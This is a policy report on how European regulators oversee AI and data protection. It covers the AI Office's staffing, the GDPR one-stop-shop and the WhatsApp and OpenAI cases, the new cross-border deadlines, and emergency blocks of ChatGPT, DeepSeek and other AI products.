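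The best-known demand is for 160 staff by 2030. It comes from a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least that many to supervise general-purpose models, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Eight think tanks and dozens of experts made the same demand in an open letter, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026). The common comparison between the 160 and the 36 officials exaggerates the gap, because the larger number seems to cover the work of both units.

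The Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people, or roughly 70% of the target, with three years to go. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) puts the expansion at 38 people, and MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* puts it at 53. These plans probably overlap, so the figures should not be added together. The safety unit had not visibly grown by late September.

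The AI Office's work has grown, however. It now also supervises AI systems built on their provider's own model, and those that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. These cases could concern, for example, a chatbot that does not identify itself as a machine or an unlabelled deepfake. They will attract far more public attention than testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and both need some of the same staff.

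It is unclear how many staff would be enough. With at most about 15 companies under the systemic-risk rules, 71 staff would mean nearly five per company, a far higher ratio than at any data protection authority. But each company may release several models a year, and a serious test of one model can take a team weeks. The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

The safety unit has done better than many data protection authorities at finding technical staff. Most of its members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Keeping them may be harder. The European Commission's (2026) recruitment notice for the two units offers an initial one-year contract that can be extended to six years in total. Staff hired on these terms who become good at testing models will eventually have to find another job, and the companies under supervision are obvious employers.

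Other governments also compete for the same people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two members of the AI Office moved in 2025 to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million.

### What complaints would do to a combined regulator

The AI Office has opened channels for complaints from citizens, businesses, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, as Politis reported. Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act does not give the public a right to an investigation and an answer, so the office can set its own priorities more freely than a data protection authority can. But people with a genuine grievance may never hear what happened to their complaint.

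A combined regulator that took rights seriously would have to offer complainants something closer to what the GDPR gives them. It would face the same pressure as the Irish and Austrian authorities, but postponing its other work could do more harm. Suppose it has 100 staff, with 60 handling complaints and 40 testing advanced models. In one year complaints rise by 45% and the budget by 4%, as in Ireland. If each person handles as many complaints as before, the regulator needs 87 people for complaints. Its budget pays for 104 staff, which leaves 17 to test models, fewer than half the original 40.

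The regulator could instead let complaints wait, as Ireland's regulator mostly did. But complainants can sue over a delay and newspapers can write about their cases, while a skipped test has no victim until something goes wrong. Nobody files a complaint that a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, so a regulator that lets complaints set its agenda will learn about the largest risks last.

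Complaints work can crowd out safety testing even though the two need different staff. A lawyer who handles complaints about loan decisions cannot test a model for dangerous capabilities, and few engineers would agree to handle loan complaints. This would slow the crowding out, but when an engineer leaves, the regulator can still hire a caseworker instead. After a few budget rounds, the testing team is much smaller without anyone having decided to shrink it.

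AI may also reduce the work of handling complaints. According to FRA, data protection authorities already use templates, group complaints and automate some of the work. Current models could do much of the sorting and drafting, which might offset the extra work from complaints written with AI. But it would be unwise to count on this, because a person at the authority still has to answer for the decision if either side challenges it in court.

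The more dependable protection is a ring-fenced budget, meaning money that the regulator may spend on only one of its duties. FRA recommends that each data protection authority have its own line in the state budget and decide how to spend the money. For a combined regulator, that freedom is part of the problem, because managers would move money towards whichever duty was under most pressure. Parliament could instead set a minimum for safety and a minimum for rights, and let the regulator divide the rest. Both minimums are necessary, because after a serious AI accident the pressure would shift towards safety and managers would move staff from complaints to the safety team.

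The money for complaints should also rise with the number of complaints, or people will wait longer for an answer even if that money is ring-fenced. The independent reviews of each authority's workload that FRA proposes would supply the figures. The regulator needs the freedom to pay specialists well and hire them quickly, since Portugal's experience suggests that an authority can have money in its budget and still lack staff.

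The regulator's initial size also matters. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the heads of the national authorities and settles disputes between them, had 47 staff supporting it in 2025 and secured an increase for 2026. In the EDPB's *Clarity in action*, an interviewer asked Isabelle Vereecken, head of the EDPB's secretariat, what advice would have been useful in 2018, when the secretariat began. She answered "start bigger", especially with requests for staff.

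## Cases that cross borders

Under the one-stop-shop, a single lead authority handles most cases against a company that operates across the EU. An AI regulator would need a similar arrangement because a handful of companies supply their models to nearly every country.

### How the one-stop-shop works

Under Article 56 of the GDPR, the lead authority is the one in the country of the company's main EU establishment, usually its central administration or the office that makes the key decisions about its use of personal data. If authorities disagree about which of them should lead, the EDPB chooses. Another authority can handle a case that affects only people in its own country, unless the lead authority decides to handle it.

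Ireland's Data Protection Commission says that about two-thirds of the cross-border complaints on which it has led came through an authority in another country. In one of them, someone had asked Cubic Telecom for a copy of their data, and a support contractor mistook the request for an instruction to delete it. The complaint went to the authority in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which passed it to the Commission. The Commission reprimanded the company in July 2025.

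Under Article 60, the lead authority investigates, shares what it finds, and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. They can object that the draft is wrong about whether the company broke the law, or that the proposed penalty or order does not comply with the GDPR. They must also show that the draft poses a significant risk to people's rights or, where relevant, to the free flow of data within the EU. If nobody objects, the draft binds them all. Otherwise, the lead authority can stand by the draft or revise it, and a revision gives the others two more weeks to respond.

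A lead authority that rejects an objection must send the dispute to the EDPB, which settles it under Article 65. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2021* (2025) make clear that this also applies when the lead authority thinks an objection isn't relevant or properly reasoned. The EDPB has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and can take a second month if the case is complex. If it can't reach that majority in time, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the ruling, and the company can appeal it in the lead authority's national courts. When the authorities reject a complaint, the authority that received the complaint issues the rejection, so the complainant can challenge it in their home courts.

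Companies wanted this system because it spares them 27 separate investigations of the same product. Under the GDPR, the lead authority is a company's "sole interlocutor", a phrase quoted in the Data Protection Commission's *Statistical report on OSS cross-border complaints* (2022). A company without an establishment in the EU doesn't qualify and has to answer to each national authority.

The other aim was consistency, so that the same practice would not be legal in Dublin and illegal in Paris. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2020* (2022) describe agreement between the authorities as the ultimate goal, with a binding decision if they can't agree. Many disagreements are settled without one. In 2025 an authority objected to an Irish draft decision about Microsoft's deletion of a user's files, the two authorities agreed on a revised text, and all the others accepted it.

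### The WhatsApp case

The Irish authority opened an inquiry into WhatsApp in December 2018, after complaints from users and non-users. It examined whether the company had told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including what it shared with other companies in the Meta group. The inquiry covered non-users because WhatsApp took their phone numbers from its users' address books.

The Irish authority sent its draft decision to its counterparts in December 2020, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *GDPR* (2026). ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* gives the proposed fine as "€50", evidently a misprint for €50 million. Several authorities objected, and the Irish authority could not reach agreement with them.

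The EDPB issued Binding Decision 1/2021 on 28 July 2021. It required the Irish authority to find additional breaches and raise the fine, as Pingen (2026) explains in *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions*. It also held that the scrambled codes WhatsApp made from phone numbers were still personal data. In August, the Irish authority issued its final decision, which reprimanded WhatsApp, ordered it to change its practices, and imposed fines of €225 million, more than four times the figure in the draft.

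The whole process took 32 months, and most of the delay came from the single authority that worked on the case first. The other authorities waited 24 months for a draft they could formally object to. The dispute among the 27 countries that followed, including the EDPB's ruling, took only about eight.

WhatsApp appealed against the Irish decision in the Irish courts. It also asked the EU's General Court to annul the EDPB's ruling. In December 2022 the General Court refused to hear that case, on the grounds that the ruling was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could challenge the final decision in Ireland.

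The Court of Justice disagreed on 10 February 2026, in case C-97/23 P. It held that the EDPB's ruling directly changed WhatsApp's legal position, because the Irish authority could not depart from it. WhatsApp could therefore challenge the ruling in the EU courts, and the Court sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether the company had broken the law. The EU courts had not yet considered that question, more than seven years after the inquiry began.

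WhatsApp welcomed the judgment and called the EDPB an "unelected authority", according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). The complaint is a little odd, since the Charter deliberately keeps data protection out of elected politicians' hands. But a body that can force another regulator to multiply a fine should have to defend its reasoning in court, and the Irish authority could hardly defend findings it had not wanted to make.

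The drawback is that a company can now fight the same penalty in two court systems at once. Meta had already tried to use this overlap by asking the Irish courts to pause its appeal against a different decision until WhatsApp's EU case ended. The High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal overturned the pause in May 2025. Similar actions by Meta and TikTok were waiting in the EU courts, according to LexisNexis' *EU Court of Justice opens direct actions before General Court* (2026), and the WhatsApp judgment could allow them to proceed.

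### Is Ireland a bottleneck?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *2023 DPA report* lists Ireland's data protection authority as the lead authority for Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and many others. The Dutch authority leads for Netflix and Uber, Luxembourg's for Amazon, and Sweden's for Spotify. If the Irish authority is slow or lenient, people throughout the EU lose protection against most of the largest platforms.

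Johnny Ryan, a campaigner at the council, made this argument to an Irish parliamentary committee in April 2021. He said the authority had delivered decisions in only four of the 196 cases it led, and called Ireland the "bottleneck" of enforcement against Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple, according to RTÉ's *Ireland 'bottleneck of GDPR investigation and enforcement' in EU*.

The best-known figure comes from the same hearing. *Irish DPC "handles" 99,93% of GDPR complaints, without decision?* (2021), by the campaign group noyb, compares the more than 10,000 complaints reported for 2020 with the six or seven formal decisions the authority planned for 2021. By that comparison, at least 99.93% of complaints would not lead to a decision.

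This number is weaker evidence than it seems because it compares one year's complaints with the next year's planned decisions and counts every settled complaint as one without a result. It is also a poor measure of cross-border cases, because most complaints to the Irish authority come from people in Ireland, as noyb (2023) acknowledged when it updated the figures. By then the authority had received 19,581 complaints in five years and issued 37 formal decisions, eight of them based on a complaint.

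The EDPB's rulings are better evidence. Over five years it overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in cross-border investigations, and only one decision by any other country's authority, according to The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog’s data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023). The sample is small, since the ICCL counted eight Irish decisions, six of which were overruled. But the authorities that overruled Ireland had seen the files, so their judgment is harder to dismiss than a campaign group's. Ireland also isn't the only lead authority that its counterparts have found too lenient. In July 2026 the EDPB overturned a Belgian decision to dismiss a complaint about a broadcaster's cookie banner, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *McCann FitzGerald warns on cookies ruling* (2026).

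Helen Dixon, then head of the Irish authority, told the committee in 2021 that Irish law required it to handle complaints, which could mean settling them, but did not require it to produce a decision on any of them. Dixon also thought the criticism was partly political, because some of the authorities complaining about Ireland had opposed the one-stop-shop from the beginning. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the EDPB kept finding the Irish drafts too weak.

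The authority's later figures support part of this defence. By the end of 2025 it had taken the lead on 1,927 valid cross-border complaints and concluded 1,519 of them, or 79%, according to the Data Protection Commission. Of the 208 it concluded that year, 163 ended in an amicable resolution, where the company and the complainant settle. Only six ended in a formal decision, and none of these imposed a fine. The authority received 315 new cross-border complaints in 2025, so the number waiting still grew.

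A settlement is probably better than a formal decision several years later for someone who wants a copy of their data or an account deleted. But a settlement doesn't establish whether the practice was legal, and a company can satisfy each person who complains while treating everyone else as before. noyb also says it regularly receives evidence of complaints closed without the complainant's consent.

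Ireland's strongest reply is the size of its fines. It has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, more than any other data protection authority, although it collected only €125,000 in 2025 while companies fought the large fines in court. Other authorities deserve some of the credit, since their objections added about €175 million in the WhatsApp case alone. But they agreed to Ireland's largest fine of 2025, €530 million against TikTok for sending Europeans' data to China. This suggests that Ireland now proposes tougher penalties or consults the other authorities better beforehand.

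The unfinished Google inquiries are harder to defend. Ryan complained in 2018 about real-time bidding, the auctions in which advertisers compete to show an advert to a particular person. The Irish authority opened an inquiry into Google's advertising exchange in 2019, and another into its use of location data in 2020. Neither inquiry led to any of the ten final decisions the authority issued in 2025. The authority had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of that year.

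The objection procedure applies to draft decisions, so it can correct a weak decision much more easily than a missing one. When Ireland proposed too small a fine for WhatsApp, the other authorities could raise it within months, but they had nothing to object to while Ireland proposed nothing about Google. They can ask a lead authority for help or for a joint investigation, and they can take temporary measures at home in an emergency, but they cannot take over the case.

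Ireland received 21% of the complaints that authorities referred to each other in the period ITPro covered, a smaller share than the word "bottleneck" implies. The problem is which companies those complaints concern. More staff in Ireland would solve only part of it, because one authority would still decide which inquiries come first for the whole EU.

### Ireland's court case against the EDPB

A lead authority can also protect a company, deliberately or not, by investigating too little. In 2018 noyb complained about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Irish authority found that the companies had no legal basis for using ordinary personal data for behavioural advertising, but it did not properly investigate their use of the data the GDPR protects most strictly, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. In December 2022 the EDPB ordered it to investigate that too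 and produce new draft decisions.

The Irish authority asked the General Court to annul this order, arguing that the EDPB may settle a dispute about a draft decision but may not require an investigation of additional issues. The court rejected this argument in January 2025 in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025). It held that other authorities may object to the scope of an investigation as well as its conclusions, so the EDPB can order a lead authority to widen the investigation or start a new one. The Irish authority also had to pay the EDPB's legal costs, according to The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog’s case against EU data board* (2025).

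The Irish position had some merit. An independent authority would normally choose its own priorities, and the EDPB can order work that the Irish taxpayer has to fund. But if the court had agreed, a lead authority could have kept any awkward question out of a case by not investigating it. Less than two weeks before the judgment, noyb had withdrawn its own action in the Irish courts, which concerned issues in the same complaints that it said the Irish authority had failed to investigate. The other authorities achieved more than noyb did, though the complaints were more than six years old by the time of the judgment.

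### New deadlines from 2027

The EU responded to these delays with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which it published in December 2025. It came into force on 1 January 2026, as McMahon notes in *New regulation to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement*, but applies only from 2 April 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *Cross-border processing complaints* (2025). The main deadlines, in the European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), are as follows:

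| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Local authority forwards a complaint | 6 weeks |
| Receiving authority confirms that it will lead | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority sends the others a summary of the key issues | 3 months after confirming |
| Lead authority submits a draft decision | 15 months after confirming, with one extension of up to 12 months |
| Draft decision in a simple case | 12 months after confirming |
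| Lead authority revises a disputed draft or refers it to the EDPB | 3 months after the period for objections |

A complicated complaint could therefore take about two and a half years to reach a draft, and more than three years to reach a final decision if the authorities disagree. The WhatsApp inquiry, often cited as slow, produced its draft in 24 months and would have met the extended limit of 27. It is also unclear when the initial 15-month period would start for inquiries like this one, which the authority opened on its own initiative, because the period runs from a step that the regulation describes only for complaints.

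Missing a deadline doesn't invalidate the decision, which is sensible because a company could otherwise escape a penalty by dragging out the case. But a missed deadline still has two consequences. A court must take it into account when a complainant sues over inaction. And if the lead authority has used its extension and still produces no draft, another authority that had warned of a need to act can impose temporary measures in its own country without having to prove urgency. This second rule is probably the most useful in the regulation, because it gives the other authorities a way to respond to a missing draft.

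The regulation also settles a long-running dispute over what it means to handle a complaint, by requiring every cross-border complaint to end in a decision that can be challenged in court. An authority can close a case early if the company has stopped the alleged breach, but the complainant has four weeks to object. A complainant who doesn't reply is treated as agreeing, so people who miss or misunderstand the letter will lose their chance to object.

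Disputes about scope will move to the start of the case. If the authorities cannot agree on what to investigate after a complaint, the lead authority must ask the EDPB to decide before continuing. In return, the other authorities mostly lose the right to raise the scope again once they see the draft. This should prevent a repeat of the dispute over noyb's 2018 complaints, but it requires authorities to spot gaps early, from a summary. The rule does not cover investigations that an authority opens on its own initiative.

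The new investigation deadlines apply only to complaints filed and inquiries opened after the start date, so the older Google inquiries can continue without a deadline.

Critics doubt that the law will speed things up much. *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the deadlines but objected that lead authorities keep too much discretion and that complainants get no shared case file. The second objection holds for the final text, which creates an electronic file for each case but lets only the authorities open it directly. EDRi also described 12 months as the deadline for regular cases, but in the adopted law it applies only to simple ones.

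During the negotiations, noyb's *EU pledged to improve GDPR cooperation* counted roughly ten types of procedure in the draft and predicted slower cases. Authorities reported taking about eight months on average to reach a decision, so noyb argued that a much longer limit might allow them to slow down. The comparison is a bit unfair because the average includes many easy cases. noyb also warned that it might ask the EU courts to annul the law, according to MLex's *Noyb criticizes EU GDPR procedural rule changes, warns of court challenge* (2025).

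Some governments also had doubts when the member states adopted the regulation. The Czech Republic complained of rigid deadlines and extra administrative work for authorities that already had new duties under other digital laws, while Estonia thought the text might be too unclear. The Council of the European Union's *Statement by the Czech Republic* (2025) contains both countries' statements. The Czech concern about extra work is hard to dismiss, because an understaffed authority may meet a deadline by narrowing its cases.

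### A home country or a central regulator for AI

A one-stop-shop for AI would give each developer a lead regulator in one country. The first difficulty is that most of the companies building the most advanced models could largely choose their regulator, because they come from the United States or China and can decide where in the EU to put their European headquarters.

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, so the authority could act without waiting for another country's regulator. A court later annulled the fine that followed. In 2024 OpenAI made its Dublin office its main EU establishment and Ireland took over as lead authority, which reduced the number of regulators that could readily act against the company.

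With so few developers, the concentration could easily be worse than in data protection. If three or four of them settled in the same country, its regulator would be responsible for overseeing most of the catastrophic risk in Europe, and the government that set its budget would also want the jobs and tax revenue. The Court of Justice warned of this kind of government interest in its German ruling.

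Cross-border cases are also slow. The Irish authority opened its inquiry into the use of Europeans' posts on X to train the Grok models in April 2025, and was still gathering information at the end of the year. Under the new deadlines, it could take more than two years to propose a decision. By then the company would have replaced the models several times. A decision could still change how the company trains later models. That may be enough in a privacy case, but it would not stop a model that is helping people carry out cyberattacks now.

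The AI Act puts advanced models under one central regulator, the Commission. There are good reasons for this. A central body does not have to argue about who leads or wait for 26 other regulators to comment, and it can bring the few available experts together in one place.

But central enforcement also removes the check that worked best in the WhatsApp case. The other authorities had the power to reject Ireland's draft and used it to get a stronger result. If a central AI regulator decides that a model is safe enough, or proposes a trivial fine, no other regulator can overrule it. If it never opens a case, the rest of Europe is in the same position as it has been with Google.

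A central AI regulator therefore needs something like the rule on missed deadlines. National authorities should be able to ask it to open a case and get a reasoned answer by a fixed date. If the regulator misses that date, they should be able to temporarily restrict the system in their own country. Developers would dislike this because it brings back some of the fragmentation that the one-stop-shop was meant to end. The restriction would have to be short and open to quick review in court. Otherwise, one overcautious authority could keep disrupting a product that the others considered safe.

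Protecting rights also requires local offices. Someone whom an AI system has wrongly refused a benefit should be able to complain nearby and in their own language, and the data protection authorities handle such complaints reasonably well. A combined regulator could keep local offices for complaints and have them send evidence about the underlying model to the centre. It would need to make sure the evidence arrives, since a hundred similar complaints spread across ten countries may look like isolated mistakes to each office.

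Neither arrangement solves the problem of evidence held abroad. During the Irish inquiry into its transfers to China, TikTok said that it stored no European users' data on servers there and that staff in China only had remote access. In April 2025, after the Irish authority had sent its draft decision to the other authorities, the company admitted that some of the data had been on Chinese servers. The Irish authority opened a second inquiry that July and inspected TikTok's offices in November. An AI regulator that relies on a developer's own account of tests run in California could make the same mistake about a dangerous model, and a second inquiry might come too late. The regulator should require developers to provide access to the model and the original test records as a condition of selling in its market.

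There is no equivalent of the EDPB outside the EU. If every country regulated its own developers, the US government would oversee most of the leading ones, and other countries would have no vote to overrule it. Until they have one, a regulator in Europe or Britain has to keep the power to investigate foreign models itself and exclude them from its market.

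## Emergency orders against AI products

A regulator that finds a dangerous AI model on the market may have only days to act, while an ordinary cross-border data protection case takes years. Data protection authorities also have faster powers. Italy's authority, the Garante, has used them against several AI products, most famously ChatGPT in 2023.

### The emergency powers

A data protection authority's main power here is to limit or ban data processing under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR. Using it usually takes an online service offline in the authority's country. But if the company's main establishment is elsewhere in the EU, this power normally belongs to the lead authority there.

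Article 66 lets any authority concerned skip the normal procedure and impose provisional measures immediately if people's rights urgently need protection. These measures apply only in the authority's own country and last three months at most. If the authority wants measures that last longer or apply more widely, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, which must be adopted within two weeks by a simple majority.

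In some countries an authority can also ask a court to stop the processing. This is slower than issuing its own order, because the authority must first persuade a judge, but a court order is harder for a company to ignore.

### How Italy blocked ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when it had no EU establishment and therefore no lead authority.

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day and wrote to everyone the bug might have affected, including 440 people in Italy, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

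The Garante learned of the breach from the press and widened its investigation. On 30 March, ten days after the breach, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, and produced false information about people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although it intended the service for people over 13. Italy was the first European country to block the chatbot, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Italian watchdog's temporary block on ChatGPT*.

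The Garante's president issued the order alone, under an internal rule for urgent cases, and the full board ratified it on 8 April. OpenAI shut off access in Italy, offered on 3 April to meet the authority, and spoke to the board by video two days later. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to bring the service back, and these required it to:

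- explain to users and non-users how it used their data for training
- let people object to this use, and have false information about them corrected or deleted
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training
- ask users' ages before letting them in.

The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and propose a proper age-verification system by 31 May.

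Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. The Garante seems to have accepted a little less than it had asked for. It had demanded an age gate that kept out everyone under 18, but OpenAI admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who said a parent had agreed.

The later conditions caused more trouble. OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers and counted a press interview with its chief technology officer as part of the campaign. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the campaign's content with it beforehand, and later cited this failure as one of the grounds for its fine. For age checks, OpenAI hired the company Yoti, which could estimate a user's age from a selfie or read it from an identity document. Yoti told OpenAI only the result, but a privacy order had still led people to show their faces or documents to another company.

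The Garante then took another 18 months to reach a final decision, and lost in court:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens formal proceedings against OpenAI |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish authority recognises OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment and becomes lead authority |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million and orders a six-month media campaign, which it announces on 20 December |
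| 21 March 2025 | The Rome court suspends the fine, on condition that OpenAI provides a guarantee for the full amount |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the whole decision |
| 28 May 2026 | The court's reasoning becomes public |

### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that Italy no longer had jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that set up their first EU establishment while a case against them is pending. Under that opinion, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already reached a final decision. The Garante had not reached one by 15 February 2024, so it should have sent the case to Ireland.

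The Garante had sent part of the case, passing on the infringements it thought were ongoing and keeping those it considered finished, such as OpenAI's failure to report the breach to it. The judge found no legal basis for this division and added that courts would have to examine the merits of a case just to find out which authority could hear it. Other national authorities investigating OpenAI had already sent their files to Ireland.

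It isn't clear that Ireland can take over everything Italy has lost. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that the Irish authority can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, which would leave no authority able to punish it. By contrast, the law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up all the allegations.

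Christakis and Monga are probably right to worry about the unreported breach. OpenAI had 72 hours to report it, and that time had run out before it incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023. OpenAI said it had reported the breach to the Irish authority on 23 March and expected that authority to tell the others, but Ireland did not become its lead authority until almost a year later. They have less reason to worry about the use of personal data in training, which continued after the Irish office opened.

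The ruling also lets other companies from outside the EU avoid a fine by launching without an office there, accepting any temporary orders, and then setting up in the EU country of their choice before any authority reaches a final decision. PPC Land calls this a playbook for non-EU providers. The court did not find that OpenAI had planned this, and OpenAI told the Garante that it was already setting up its Irish subsidiary before the breach.

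No appeal appears to be pending. In June 2026 the Garante could still have appealed to Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land, but the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists nothing after the annulment of 18 March 2026. The Garante says it has "temporarily" removed the decision from its website.

The court found no fault with the emergency order that took ChatGPT offline in March 2023, only with the fine that came 19 months later. Italy had jurisdiction when the order was issued, and the judge accepted that even the formal proceedings of January 2024 had begun lawfully.

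### Other attempts to stop a product quickly

Italy acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that millions of people downloaded within days of its release. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two companies behind it what data they collected and how they used it for training, and gave them 20 days to answer (Garante, 2025). The companies denied operating in Italy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, and the Garante blocked them on 30 January. Romano reports that its objections included that they stored the data in China and had not appointed a representative in the EU.

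The block on DeepSeek has lasted much longer than the one on ChatGPT. D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, explains that the order was definitive from the start. It was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). OpenAI offered within days to cooperate, and ChatGPT was back in a month, while DeepSeek denied that Italy had any authority over it.

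The block applies to the companies' handling of Italians' data, but DeepSeek has also released its model for anyone to download, and people in Italy can run a copy on their own computers. An order like this can shut down a chatbot but can't recall a model the developer has already released.

About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek. Christakis and Monga warn that all the pending cases could collapse if the company opened an EU office. Italy's block on DeepSeek may be more likely to survive, since the Garante, the country's data protection authority, has already made its decision.

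On 3 October 2025 the Garante announced an order to immediately stop Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people (Garante, *Press Room*). It had begun looking into deepfakes after several people reported them during the year (Garante, 2026). This order probably has the clearest case for urgency, because each picture can do lasting harm to somebody who never used the app.

In August 2024, Ireland's authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers over AI before. But the agreement covered only posts that X had used between May and August 2024, and Grok stayed on the market. The Irish authority's slower inquiry into Grok's training did not begin until April 2025.

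The Irish authority has also stopped a project without an order. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train its models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details. This worked because Meta had announced its plans in advance, which let the authority act before the training began.

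Norway's 2023 action against Meta is the best example of the use of Article 66, although it concerned targeted advertising rather than an AI product. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. The Irish authority had found Meta's legal basis for the advertising unlawful around the start of the year, and the Court of Justice ruled against Meta on 4 July. Ten days later, the Norwegian authority banned the practice in Norway for three months. Meta did not comply, so the authority imposed a penalty of one million kroner a day, and an Oslo court refused to block it. The Norwegian authority then asked the EDPB for an urgent decision, and in October the EDPB instructed the Irish authority to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

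Italy's case against Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, ended in a fine rather than a block. The Garante announced the fine on 9 July 2026, nearly four years after the service opened to the public. The fine was €158,000, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. The complaints included inadequate age checks, and the company must also make some profiles private, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale generativa accessibile ai minori il Garante privacy* (2026). OpenAI was fined about 95 times as much for a similar failure and several others.

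| Case | Time to action | What changed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | 10 days after the breach | Service blocked for about four weeks, then new notices, objection forms and age checks | The Garante lifted the block once OpenAI met its conditions; a court annulled the later fine |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | 2 days after the first questions | Chatbot blocked | Still in force in March 2026 |
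| Clothoff, Italy, 2025 | No single trigger; people reported deepfakes during 2025 | Order to stop immediately | No known ruling against it |
| Grok, Ireland, 2024 | About 3 months after the training began | X stopped using the posts | Yes, by agreement |
| Meta advertising, Norway, 2023 | 10 days after the Court of Justice ruling | Three-month ban in Norway | The EDPB had it extended across the European Economic Area |
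| Character.AI, Italy, 2026 | Nearly 4 years after launch | Fine and required changes | No known ruling against it |

### Why the fastest orders were fast

Italy's Garante could act alone when it imposed the two quickest blocks of AI products, on ChatGPT and DeepSeek, because neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek had an EU establishment at the time. It did not have to consult a lead authority or argue that the case was exceptional. The Irish authority has since become OpenAI's lead authority. To block ChatGPT again, Italy would normally have to use Article 66, and the block would expire after three months unless the EDPB or the Irish authority took over. The speed of the 2023 ChatGPT block is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a national authority could act today against an AI company with an EU establishment.

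Both products were also already in public use. ChatGPT had been available for four months when the Garante acted, and the agency noticed the problem only after a newspaper reported a bug. A safety regulator would often have to act before release, when users and journalists could not yet report problems, so it would need warnings from the developer or from its own tests.

The orders also applied to only one country. This limit is tolerable in privacy cases, since a ban in Italy does protect the data of people in Italy. It is much worse for catastrophic risk, because somebody in Austria could use the same model to prepare a cyberattack on an Italian hospital, and the Italian ban would not prevent it.

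None of the authorities had to find that a model could cause a catastrophe. The Garante's nine conditions for ChatGPT dealt with notices, legal bases, objections, false information about people, and users' ages, so a chatbot that gave clear instructions for making a nerve agent could have met them all.

Authorities can sometimes use privacy law to deal with a physical danger. In January 2021 the Garante restricted TikTok's processing of data after the death of a girl in Palermo, and by May TikTok had removed over 500,000 accounts of Italian children under 13. But the Garante had to treat the problem as a matter of children's data and age checks. That approach suits a social network fairly well but hardly fits a model that can find flaws in a power grid's software.

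### Did the ChatGPT block do any good?

The case for the block is that it changed the product quickly. Within weeks OpenAI had published a proper privacy notice, given people a way to keep their data out of training, and started asking their age. Some of these changes went further than the order required. The new opt-out form was open to all European users, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, so an order that bound only Italy also helped people in other countries.

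The Cross-Border Data Forum's essay probably goes too far in arguing that OpenAI would have made none of these changes voluntarily. OpenAI had drafted an assessment of its privacy risks in February 2023 and updated its privacy policy six days before the breach. But the updated policy was only in English and did not cover non-users whose data had gone into ChatGPT's training. The block almost certainly brought the changes forward, and it made them more thorough.

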